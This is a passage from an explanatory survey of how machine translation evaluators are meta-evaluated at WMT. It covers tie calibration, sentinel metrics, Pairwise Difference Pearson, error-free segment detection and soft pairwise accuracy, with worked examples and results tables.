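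Tie calibration can also produce a poor threshold when a data set contains very different tasks. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* applies tie calibration to evaluators of general-purpose language models. GPT-4, used as a judge, tied about as often as the human raters, while BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference, tied much less often. The paper fits one threshold per evaluator across all tasks, because a separate threshold for a task where the humans tied every pair could grow to the evaluator's whole score range, and the evaluator would then get every pair right.

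Calibration seems to add ties in sensible places. Most human ties in the MQM data are between error-free translations, so a good evaluator should gain ties mainly among its high scores. Deutsch and colleagues checked this for Metric-X and found that the newly tied pairs lay towards the top of its score range. A single threshold is still crude, because it treats a gap between two excellent translations the same as an equal gap between two poor ones.

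Since $\epsilon$ does not always carry over, researchers normally choose it on the same data they use to rank the evaluators. Fitting a setting on the test data is usually a mistake in machine learning, but Deutsch and colleagues defend it here by treating $\epsilon$ as a latent variable, an unknown quantity that is part of the comparison rather than the evaluator. They argue that the comparison stays fair because every evaluator gets its best threshold on the same data.

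This defence is partly convincing, because a single number fitted to the 120,000 by-item pairs of the WMT22 English–German data leaves little room for overfitting. But it also depends on a threshold being able to help every evaluator equally, which Perrella and colleagues dispute.

### Sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues built the first sentinel metrics to look for flaws in WMT's meta-metrics. They trained three on WMT's human scores from 2017 to 2022, giving each only one of the texts an evaluator would normally use: the source, the reference translation or the translation to be scored (the candidate). The source-only and reference-only sentinels have no information about the translation they score. The candidate-only sentinel can recognise clumsy language but cannot check whether the meaning is right. If any sentinel ranks high, the meta-metric is rewarding something other than good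 judgment.

The sentinels first exposed the problem with comparing translations of different sources. Without grouping, the source-only sentinel had a Pearson correlation of 0.540 with the human scores on the WMT23 Chinese–English data, higher than COMET (0.396) and GEMBA-MQM (0.449). GEMBA-MQM is a version of GEMBA that prompts GPT-4 to list errors and derives an MQM-style score from them. With grouping by item, the sentinel's correlation fell to 0 and GEMBA-MQM moved into the top group.

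Some leading evaluators may rely on the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble had the highest ungrouped correlation with the human scores (0.650), but it correlated even more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750). The two are similar neural networks trained on largely the same data, which may explain part of the correlation between them.

Grouping by item does not prevent the candidate-only sentinel from ranking highly. DiIanni and Deutsch report an $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ of 0.517 for it on the WMT24 English–German data, where it ranked sixth of 26 evaluators. COMET-22 scored lower, at 0.482, although it uses the source and the reference as well as the translation. Fluency may predict many human preferences, but an evaluator that cannot detect a mistranslation, because it has only the translation, should not rank above one that can.

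### Why calibration favours continuous scores

Tie calibration can add ties to an evaluator's scores but cannot remove any. In the example with four translations, rounding the evaluator's scores to one decimal place gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. C now ties with A and B, although the humans rated it worse than both. Accuracy falls to 4 of 6, while the unrounded scores could reach 6 of 6. No threshold can repair this, because identical scores tie even when $\epsilon$ is 0.

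Perrella and colleagues measured the effect with two more sentinels. They added a tiny amount of random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which both take only a limited set of values. The noise was too small to reverse the order of two different scores, so it only broke ties at random. A fair method should rank the noisy versions no higher than the originals.

They then varied the human tie rate in the WMT23 Chinese–English data by removing tied or untied pairs at random. They recalibrated every evaluator at each of 13 tie rates and averaged the results over five random samples. When human ties were rare, the noisy versions did much better than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last.

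The reason is the one-third rule from the previous section, applied only to the pairs that the evaluator ties. If the humans tied fewer than a third of those pairs, breaking the ties at random gives more correct answers than keeping them. Tie calibration cannot break the ties of an evaluator with coarse scores. With the noisy version, it can either leave the ties broken, with $\epsilon = 0$, or restore nearly all of them, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$.

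A developer can therefore add noise to coarse scores with almost no penalty under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$, and doing so can raise an evaluator's rank substantially. If a coarse evaluator ties translations that people can tell apart, that may justify ranking it below a more precise evaluator, but not below a copy of itself with noise added.

The thresholds were consistent with this explanation. For GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, the best $\epsilon$ stayed at exactly 0 until the humans tied 39% of pairs, then rose in steps separated by long flat stretches. For continuous evaluators, it changed steadily. At high tie rates, the noisy versions scored about the same as the originals. Perrella and colleagues attribute this to the design of these two sentinels, not to the comparison becoming fair.

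The official WMT23 data shows a similar pattern without resampling. Humans tied 43% of the by-item pairs in Hebrew–English and 24% in Chinese–English. The table gives the two coarse evaluators' ranks among 35 evaluators, derived from the published scores. By-item Pearson correlation serves as a comparison because it has no tie threshold.

| Evaluator | Hebrew–English, Pearson | Hebrew–English, $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ | Chinese–English, Pearson | Chinese–English, $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ |
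|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 5th | joint 3rd | 2nd | 7th |
| MaTESe | 17th | 7th | 17th | 24th |

MaTESe ranks in the same position in both language pairs by Pearson correlation. Under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$, it ranks ten places higher than that in the pair where ties are common and seven places lower in the pair where they are rare. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with noise because the two data sets also differ in language and content, but it supports the same conclusion.

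### Choosing the threshold on separate data

The usual way to avoid fitting on test data is to set some data aside. Perrella and colleagues tried this with the Chinese–English data, choosing $\epsilon$ on 20% of it and ranking the evaluators on the other 80%. The ranking changed when they changed the tie rate in the smaller part. Continuous evaluators ranked lower if that rate was very different from the 24% in the larger part, because their thresholds had been fitted to the wrong share of ties.

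Calibrating on separate data thus replaces a steady advantage for continuous evaluators with one that depends on how well the two tie rates match. Perrella and colleagues still prefer this to calibrating on the test set, but acknowledge that neither is fair. They suggest working out in advance what a given score difference means for each evaluator and treating scores within a fixed range as tied.

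Similar thresholds exist for whole systems. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a difference of 3.0 BLEU points between two systems gives 80% confidence that their human scores differ significantly. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding difference is 6.1 points. These figures apply to averages over many segments, so they cannot serve as thresholds for single translations, whose scores vary much more.

In 2025, WMT followed one of the two recommendations in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. It grouped translations by item and cited the paper, and it continued to use tie calibration.

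### The WMT25 results

The 2025 results may depend heavily on this choice. At the segment level, the three best evaluators were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which was trained on human ratings. All three measure how similar a translation is to a human reference. YiSi-1 and BERTScore do so using a language model's numerical representations of words. The general-purpose language models used as judges did far worse. The table shows some of the $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ scores that Lavie and colleagues report.

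| Evaluator | 14 language pairs with references | 2 language pairs without references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | – |
| chrF | 0.554 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | – |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.496 |
| Command A | 0.382 | 0.443 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.419 |
| AyaExpanse 8B | 0.199 | 0.337 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.193 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.176 | 0.301 |

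The human tie rate of about 19% in the language pairs with references is an inference from the source-only sentinel's score. The WMT23 Chinese–English data supports this inference, since humans tied 24% of pairs there and the sentinel scored 0.240. By the same reasoning, humans tied about 33% of pairs in the two language pairs without references.

At that 19% tie rate, a random guess at the order is right for about 40% of pairs, so random scores should reach about 0.40. For the WMT23 Chinese–English data, the expected figure is 0.38, and a random baseline scored 0.381. In 2025, all of the 12 judges except GPT-4.1 scored below 0.40 on the language pairs with references.

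Most of these models' poor results are more likely to come from ties than from judging translations worse than chance. The judges probably returned only a few different scores, such as 85, 90 and 95, and so tied many pairs that the humans separated. Claude 4 was among the best evaluators at telling better systems from worse ones, which would be very unlikely if it tended to reverse the order of single translations. Averaging over many segments turns such scores into fine distinctions between systems, but the ties remain at the segment level.

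The two language pairs without references fit this explanation. Human ties were more common there, and all 12 judges scored 1 to 14 percentage points higher than on the other 14 language pairs. The candidate-only sentinel, whose scores are continuous, stayed at about 0.49. However, the languages also differ, and the summary results do not include the judges' tie rates, so coarse scores are only a possible cause.

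Lavie and colleagues give other reasons why the results differ from those of earlier years. Besides the harder source texts, they cite a wider range of languages and translation quality, and longer, paragraph-like segments, which left fewer segments per language pair. They call the strong results of the reference-based baselines surprising and say that these need more analysis. Their reasons are compatible with an effect of coarse scores. Harder and longer texts give raters more errors to find, so human ties become rarer and a judge's ties lower its score more.

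The judges worked without a reference, which explains part of the gap between them and the three leaders, but the effect appears modest. TASER, an evaluator built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, scored 0.549 with the reference and 0.499 without it. MetricX-25, a successor to Metric-X, scored 0.539 with it and 0.524 without it. A gain of 2 to 5 points would still leave Claude 4 well behind chrF.

How a developer uses a model also matters. GEMBA-v2, which is based on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.533, compared with 0.489 for GPT-4.1 under the organisers' standard prompt. The low scores therefore don't prove that language models are unsuited to grading single translations. Newer models have also replaced most of the judges tested.

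Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy of 0.176 is puzzling because no evaluator should score below the human tie rate after calibration. The organisers may have calculated its accuracy on different pairs, for example because some of its scores were missing, or the search may not have included a threshold large enough to tie every pair. Missing scores could also have lowered other judges' results.

Researchers could test the tie explanation without collecting new labels, because the organisers have published the scores. They would only need to break each judge's ties at random and rerun the calibration. If coarse scores are the cause, most of the judges should rise above 0.40.

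## Scoring the size of differences instead of their order

Tie calibration needs a threshold because $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ counts every pair as either right or wrong. An evaluator that reverses two translations one minor error apart loses as much credit as one that ranks gibberish above a perfect translation. Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP; DiIanni and Deutsch, EMNLP 2025) needs no threshold. It compares the sizes of the human and evaluator score differences, so a near-tie affects the result far less than a large error does.

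### The formula

For two translations of the same input, let $\Delta h$ be the difference between their human scores and $\Delta m$ the difference between their evaluator scores. PDP is the Pearson correlation between $\Delta h$ and $\Delta m$, calculated once over the pairs from all inputs. Every pair goes in twice, as first minus second and as second minus first, so the order of the systems does not matter. The two entries cancel out in the averages, which are therefore zero, and Pearson's formula becomes:

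$$\mathrm{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h\,\Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

Each pair adds the product of its two differences, $\Delta h \, \Delta m$, to the numerator. This product is positive if the evaluator orders the pair correctly and negative if it reverses the order. If the humans tied the pair, $\Delta h$ is 0, so the pair only adds $(\Delta m)^2$ to the evaluator's sum in the denominator. Separating two equally good translations by a tiny amount therefore barely lowers PDP, while separating them widely lowers it noticeably.

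PDP differs from two older ways of using Pearson's coefficient at the segment level. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that the correlation between two lists of scores equals the correlation between all the pairwise differences within those lists. Taking differences doubles both the variances and the covariance, so the factor of 2 cancels. Pearson's correlation without grouping, which they call Global Pearson, is therefore also a correlation of differences, but nearly all of its pairs combine translations of different sources. PDP keeps only the pairs that share a source, which were fewer than one in a thousand in the WMT22 English–German data.

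The other older method calculates a separate Pearson correlation for each input and averages the results. It uses the same pairs as PDP but rescales each input's scores to their own range. If nine of ten translations are perfect and the tenth has one minor error, that error becomes an extreme value, and the input counts as much as one on which several systems failed badly. PDP puts all inputs on one scale. When every input has the same number of translations, PDP amounts to subtracting each input's average score and calculating a single correlation over the differences.

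Pooling also prevents inputs from dropping out of the average, as some do under $\tau_b$. PDP is undefined only for an evaluator that ties every pair in the data set, and DiIanni and Deutsch set PDP to 0 in that case.

### A tied, a close and a wide pair

Suppose a gold set has three inputs with two translations each. Humans scored the first pair as a tie, the second 1 MQM point apart and the third 10 points apart. Three evaluators produce the following differences, where a minus sign means the evaluator preferred the other translation.

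| | Tied pair | Close pair | Wide pair | $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 10 | – | – |
| Evaluator 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 9 | 2/3 | 0.99 |
| Evaluator 2 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 2/3 | 0.86 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | −0.85 |

For Evaluator 1, the numerator is $0 \times 0.2 + 1 \times (-0.5) + 10 \times 9 = 89.5$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{81.29} = 90.6$. Entering each pair twice would double every sum and leave the ratio the same.

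Each evaluator gets two of the three pairs right at its best threshold, so $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ gives all three the same score. Evaluator 1 makes its mistake on the close pair, which barely lowers its PDP. Evaluator 2 assigns a large difference to a pair the humans scored as tied, which lowers its PDP by 0.14. Evaluator 3 scores the much worse translation higher in the wide pair, and its correct answers on the other two pairs do not offset that error. The wide pair contributes 100 of the 101 units in the human sum of squares, so it almost entirely determines the result.

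### Evidence from the WMT23 and WMT24 data

DiIanni and Deutsch first looked at the candidate-only sentinel, which should rank low. On the WMT24 English–German data, it fell from 6th of 26 under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ to 16th under PDP, while COMET-22 rose from 11th to 7th. In Japanese–Chinese, the sentinel fell from 12th to 21st. But in English–Spanish, it rose from 10th to 7th, just ahead of COMET-22.

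DiIanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable because many translations had perfect human scores. All 26 evaluators had an $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ between 0.680 and 0.689 for Spanish. Their explanation is plausible, since PDP then depends on the minority of pairs that the raters scored differently, but PDP still did worse than the competing measure on this test in one of three language pairs.

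Extra human annotations provide another check, because a good meta-metric should rank them above the automatic evaluators if people are still the better judges. WMT23 had part of its data annotated two more times. In English–German, PDP ranked the two extra rounds 1st and 2nd, while $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ ranked them 5th and 8th. PDP also ranked them higher in Chinese–English, although an automatic evaluator, XCOMET-Ensemble, stayed first.

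To find out which errors each statistic rewards evaluators for catching, DiIanni and Deutsch built an artificial evaluator for each of the 23 MQM error categories in the WMT24 English–German data. Each one copied the raters' marks for its own category and ignored other errors. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether evaluators for more important categories scored higher.

| Property of the error category | Correlation with $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ | Correlation with PDP |
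|---|---|---|
| Total points deducted | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Number of errors | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Average points per error | 0.30 | 0.74 |

PDP tracks the severity of errors, while $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ tracks their number. DiIanni and Deutsch count this in favour of PDP because the points deducted for an error reflect how much raters mind it. The two statistics track the total points deducted, which combines number and severity, about equally well.

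The punctuation evaluator is better evidence for PDP than these correlations. Raters marked 1,884 punctuation errors but deducted only 0.14 points for each on average. The evaluator detects only these errors, yet it has an $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ of 0.526, close to the 0.530 of XCOMET, a leading neural metric. Its PDP is 0.038. A misplaced comma can decide which of two otherwise equal translations has the higher human score, and $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ gives full credit for getting that order right.

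DiIanni and Deutsch also added artificial errors to the English–German human scores and compared the altered scores with the originals. They measured how far each statistic fell from its value for a perfect copy towards its value for random scores. PDP and Global Pearson fell least when random noise was added to every score, and also when all of one system's scores shifted by the same amount. Shifting all the scores for one input by the same amount affected only Global Pearson. A single extreme score made PDP and Global Pearson fall more than $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ or the average of by-item correlations.

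PDP also removes the reward for breaking ties at random that Perrella and colleagues found under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$, because adding a little noise to an evaluator's scores barely changes the differences between them. On the WMT23 Chinese–English data, MaTESe, one of the two coarse evaluators in their experiment, rose from 26th of 34 entries under $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ to 11th under PDP. The other, GEMBA-MQM, moved only from 9th to 8th.

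### What PDP gives up

Because PDP multiplies differences, a few very bad translations can dominate it. Raters of the WMT24 English–German data labelled 39 passages as non-translations and deducted 25 points for each, together about 3.5% of all points deducted. An artificial evaluator that detects only these passages would rank first by PDP, with 0.459 against 0.443 for XCOMET, the best real evaluator. The artificial evaluator's $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ is 0.431, barely above the score of an evaluator that ties everything. A developer choosing between two good systems would learn little from an evaluator that can only recognise complete failures.

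DiIanni and Deutsch consider this sensitivity less serious than sensitivity to random noise, because researchers can find extreme scores by inspecting the data and can cap them. Capping works for faulty scores, but non-translations are real failures that deserve their low scores. Capping those scores means deciding how much more a complete failure should count than a serious error.

The same problem arises when developers train evaluators on score differences. The evaluator in *PEAR* (2026) reads two translations together and predicts the signed difference between their human scores, with values near zero for near-ties. It is trained with the Huber loss, which penalises small prediction errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size. This worked better than squaring all errors. PDP does not limit the influence of a single pair in this way.

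Pearson's coefficient also assumes a linear relation. Suppose four translations of one input have human scores of 0, −1, −5 and −25, and an evaluator gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The evaluator orders all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 1, but its PDP is only 0.87 because its scores are evenly spaced and the human scores are not. This penalty is irrelevant to someone who only needs to pick the best candidate, but it is useful if the size of a score difference will guide a decision, such as whether a better translation is worth a higher price.

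PDP also assumes that a 10-point difference is equally large no matter who assigned the scores, so a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who keeps most scores between 70 and 90.

### WMT's switch to PDP in 2026

In 2026, WMT ranked evaluators by PDP at the segment level and by soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. In its task description, WMT had said it would rank them by correlation with the human scores but had not named a statistic, so participants could not design their evaluators specifically for PDP. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces part of the results as averages over eight language pairs.

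| Evaluator | Type | Uses a reference | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language-model judge | no | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language-model judge | no | 0.735 |
| bytepop_pro10 | ensemble | yes | 0.733 |
| COMET-22 | trained metric | yes | 0.610 |
| chrF | character overlap | yes | 0.601 |
| xCOMET-XXL | trained metric | yes | 0.540 |
| gemba-poly | judge built on Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.510 |
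| BERTScore | similarity of word representations | yes | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | trained metric | no | 0.426 |

The order is very different from 2025, when Lavie and colleagues found that simple reference-based metrics ranked ahead of the language models at the segment level. Not every judge benefited, since gemba-poly ranks well below chrF. Proprietary models lead Tencent's selection, but the organisers titled their own report "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

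The new statistic alone does not explain the new order, because almost everything else changed as well. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than the judges used in 2025. Raters used the contrastive form of ESA. WMT26 (2026) covered 21 language pairs, about half of them new, and replaced freshly written human references with post-edited machine translations or automatically produced texts. The change in references may have hurt reference-based metrics such as chrF and BERTScore.

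The WMT24 results allow a cleaner comparison because DiIanni and Deutsch applied both $\mathrm{acc}^*_{eq}$ and PDP to the same scores. GEMBA-ESA, a judge that predicts ESA scores, ranked above chrF under both statistics in all three language pairs, but its own rank was lower under PDP in two of them. So PDP does not favour judges in general, although in 2025 it may have helped those whose coarse scores produced many ties.

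PDP values are not comparable across years either. The best evaluator in WMT24 English–German had 0.443, and the best in the 2026 table has 0.736. The eight language pairs of 2026 include English–Northern Sámi, which has little training data. Translation systems probably differ more in quality there than in English–German. Larger differences in human scores are easier to predict, and PDP gives them the most weight.

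*Hy-MT3* calls the 2026 version of PDP "screen-based" without defining the term. It probably refers to the contrastive ESA screen, which shows several translations at once. If pairs were formed only within a screen, both scores would come from the same rater at the same time, which would remove much of the variation in how strictly raters score. There would also be fewer pairs. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, 12 translations of a document filled four screens of three, which gives 12 pairs per passage within screens, compared with 66 if every translation is paired with every other. *Hy-MT3* also doesn't define "source-based", its label for the version of soft pairwise accuracy.

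### Detecting error-free translations

PDP makes near-ties matter less, but the most common kind of tie is between two error-free translations, and some users need to know when translations are error-free. WMT's new task on error-free segments treats each translation separately, so it needs no rule for ties.

WMT26 (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no errors. The cut-off matches the top band of the contrastive ESA scale, which covers translations that need little or no proofreading. Two error-free translations with scores of 85 and 100 get the same label, although PDP would treat them as 15 points apart. Ties between flawed translations have no special role. Evaluators must answer true or false for each segment without a reference, because a company deciding whether to publish a translation has no reference either.

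The ranking uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is Pearson's correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the segments that an evaluator correctly labels as error-free and as containing errors, and $FP$ and $FN$ are those it wrongly labels as error-free and as containing errors, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

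WMT chose MCC because it expected one label to be much more common than the other, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are error-free. One of WMT's three baselines never labels a segment as error-free, so it is right 90% of the time. A second evaluator labels 120 segments as error-free, 60 of them correctly. It also correctly labels 840 of the 900 segments with errors, so its accuracy is 90% too. Its MCC is 0.49, while the baseline's is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

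Most evaluators return a score, so they still need a threshold, but the threshold applies to a single score rather than to a difference between two scores. Participants in the score-prediction task were entered in this task automatically unless they opted out, and had to submit their own threshold with their scores. They therefore chose it before seeing the human labels, whereas tie calibration picks the best threshold on the test data.

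Choosing the threshold in advance was hard because contrastive ESA was new. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe how they prepared a judge built on GPT-5.4 for the task by testing candidate prompts and models on older ESA data for English–Chinese and English–German. Two candidates could separate error-free from flawed segments about equally well over the full range of thresholds, yet differ in how quickly their MCC fell when the threshold was slightly off. Garland and Berger preferred an MCC that stayed high across a wide range of thresholds to one with the highest maximum, because the best threshold for the new human scores might be different.

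The gold labels can shift too, since one marked error is enough to change a label. In the main experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, raters marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 1.5 when they saw three. If WMT's raters behaved the same way, some segments labeled error-free in 2026 would have had at least one marked error under the older display, which showed one translation at a time.

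## Soft pairwise accuracy for nearly equal systems

Whole systems almost never tie exactly, but many are nearly equal, and a meta-metric has to settle how much an evaluator's verdict on such a pair should count. From 2021 to 2023, WMT ranked evaluators at the system level by pairwise accuracy (PA), the share of system pairs that the evaluator and the human raters put in the same order. With $N$ systems:

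$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{\text{number of system pairs in the same order}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Without ties, Kendall's tau equals $2\,\mathrm{PA} - 1$, so the two measures rank evaluators identically. PA matches how developers mostly use evaluators. It replaced Pearson's correlation, which was WMT's system-level measure from 2014 to 2020 and can be dominated by a single very bad system.

PA gives every pair of systems the same weight, even when two systems are so close that a different sample of segments could reverse the human order. The evaluator gains or loses as much on such a pair as on a pair where one system is clearly better.

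PA can also take only a few values. The WMT22 English–German data has 91 system pairs, so PA has 92 possible values, from 0 pairs right to 91. Real evaluators fall within a narrow part of that range. The 21 that Thompson and colleagues compared had PAs from 0.626 (57 pairs) to 0.813 (74 pairs), a range with 18 possible values. Together they had only 11 different values, and five of them had the same PA.

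### Comparing confidence instead of winners

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares how sure the humans and the evaluator are that one system is better than the other. WMT adopted it the same year and used it again in 2025. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, let $p^h_{ij}$ be the p-value for the hypothesis that $i$ is better according to the human scores, and $p^m_{ij}$ the p-value according to the evaluator. Then:

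$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Each p-value comes from a paired permutation test. The idea is that if two systems were equally good, it would not matter which of them had produced which translation. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the two systems' average scores.
2. For each segment, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores. Each side still has exactly one translation of every segment.
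3. Calculate the difference between the averages again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (1,000 times at WMT).
5. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the difference was at least as large as the original one.

Suppose system A beats system B by 3, 2 and 1 points on three segments and loses by 1 point on a fourth, so that its total lead is 5 points. There are 16 ways to swap the two systems' scores within segments, counting the case with no swaps. Three of them, including that case, give A a lead of at least 5 points, so the p-value is 3/16, or 0.19.

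The test is one-tailed, so the p-value also shows the direction of the preference. A value near 0 means A is almost certainly better, a value near 1 means B is, and 0.5 means the scores favour neither. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 before applying the formula turns SPA back into PA.

The next table shows how much credit an evaluator gets for four made-up pairs.

| Human p-value | Evaluator p-value | Credit under PA | Credit under SPA |
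|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the top row, the humans lean very slightly towards A and the evaluator very slightly towards B. PA counts this as a complete failure, although both p-values mean that the systems are about equal. In the second row, the evaluator picks the same winner as the humans but is far more certain, so it loses 0.43 under soft pairwise accuracy. In the third row, the evaluator picks the right winner but is unsure, while the humans have no doubt. The last row, where the evaluator confidently reverses the human ranking, is the only one in which it loses nearly all credit under both measures.

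Most real pairs are less ambiguous. Thompson and colleagues plot the p-values for Prism, an older reference-based metric, on the WMT23 English–German data. The human p-values were very close to 0 or 1 for 60 of the 66 pairs, and Prism's were too for 51 of those 60. PA and SPA give the same credit on these 51 pairs. The closest pair had a human p-value of 0.53 and a Prism p-value of 0.11, so PA gives it 0 and SPA gives it 0.58.

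### Evidence that SPA is more stable

Thompson and colleagues compared SPA and PA by how stable their rankings of evaluators were, because the true ranking is unknown. They assumed that a better meta-metric depends less on which systems and segments happen to be in the data. For each of six data sets from WMT22 and WMT23, they removed systems at random, ranked the evaluators again and compared the result with the ranking from all systems. On average over 1,000 trials, SPA's ranking changed less than PA's in every data set.

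They also varied the number of segments while keeping all the systems and calculated 95% confidence intervals for two leading evaluators, xCOMET and MetricX-23. The intervals were narrower under SPA and reached their final width with fewer segments.

SPA also separates more evaluators. The table shows how many pairs of evaluators differed significantly in each data set and how many significance clusters resulted. A significance cluster is a group of evaluators that share a rank because the test did not separate them.

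| Data set | Distinct PA values / evaluators | Significant differences, PA | Significant differences, SPA | Clusters, PA | Clusters, SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 11 / 21 | 108 | 163 | 5 | 8 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 12 / 21 | 150 | 177 | 6 | 9 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 10 / 20 | 88 | 133 | 4 | 6 |
| WMT23 English–German | 12 / 25 | 171 | 206 | 5 | 6 |
| WMT23 Hebrew–English | 11 / 25 | 180 | 224 | 5 | 8 |
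| WMT23 Chinese–English | 12 / 25 | 186 | 229 | 7 | 7 |

On average, SPA found 31% more significant differences and 40% more clusters, though the gain varied widely. In the WMT23 Chinese–English data, the number of clusters did not change. SPA gave each evaluator a different value, except for two whose published scores were identical, probably because of an error in the data.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that PA is SPA plus noise from rounding. That would explain why the two measures score evaluators similarly but SPA separates more of them.

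The 2025 results show the same pattern. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level ranking with PA to check whether SPA was the reason that simple reference-based metrics had done unexpectedly well, and found that it was not. The table gives each evaluator's average over the 14 language pairs with references, followed by its cluster in brackets.

| Evaluator | SPA | PA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 (1) | 0.849 (1) |
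| Claude 4 | 0.833 (2) | 0.839 (1) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.795 (3) |
| chrF | 0.789 (4) | 0.783 (3) |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 (9) | 0.701 (5) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 (19) | 0.476 (9) |

The two measures differed by at most 0.01 for 39 of the 45 evaluators and ranked all 45 in nearly the same order, but SPA produced 20 clusters and PA only 10. Shared values cannot explain this gap, because an average over 14 language pairs can take many more values than a single PA, and almost all the evaluators had different averages. The result supports the claim that rounding adds noise. Switching to SPA also changes which differences count as established far more than it changes which evaluator ranks higher.

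### How the number of segments changes the target

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the quality of the systems. Suppose that raters prefer system A to system B by 0.1 points on average, that the difference varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that an evaluator has an equally weak preference for B. If these figures stay the same as the number of segments grows, the p-values are approximately:

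| Segments | Human p-value | Evaluator p-value | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.00 |

The credit fell from 0.74 to 0 even though the systems and the evaluator stayed the same. With enough segments, every p-value approaches 0 or 1 unless the systems are exactly equal, and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy (PA). The annotation budget therefore partly determines the human p-values that an evaluator's p-values have to match.

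This objection is a deduction from the formula, not a published experimental result. Thompson and colleagues did study how SPA behaves with few segments, but they examined the width of the confidence intervals, not whether the value being estimated changes with the number of segments. That number varies enough between years to matter. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026), a study of how the choice of systems affects meta-evaluation, lists 527 English–German segments for WMT21, 1,315 for WMT22 and 487 for WMT24, so an SPA of 0.85 in one of these years does not mean the same as 0.85 in another.

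The problem may be worse outside WMT because human labels are often scarcer there. *GreekBarBench* (2025) uses SPA to compare language-model judges with legal experts who graded free-text answers to legal questions. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses it to assess evaluators of translated speech.

SPA also does not distinguish between two causes of human uncertainty. The raters may be unsure because the systems are equally good, or because they scored too few segments to detect a real difference. In the second case, the evaluator with a p-value of 0.02 in the earlier example may be right, and SPA penalises it for detecting a difference that the human sample was too small to show. Developers often want an evaluator that can detect such differences.

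When two systems are equally good, the human p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, rather than reliably near 0.5. One time in ten it will be below 0.05 or above 0.95. If the evaluator's p-value for such a pair is 0.5, its credit will be between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. If the evaluator's p-value is close to 0 or 1, its average credit is about 0.5. Chance therefore still affects the credit under SPA, but less than under PA.

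This difference gives developers a reason to reduce an overconfident evaluator's confidence. If random noise in the segment scores raised its p-value from 0.02 to 0.20, its credit for a pair with a human p-value of 0.45 would rise from 0.57 to 0.75, even though its judgments had become worse. The same noise would lower its credit on pairs that the humans clearly separate, so adding noise would help only an evaluator that is overconfident relative to the raters on many pairs. These points also follow from the formula, and a test on WMT's published scores is needed to show whether adding noise helps in practice.

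### Significance is not validity

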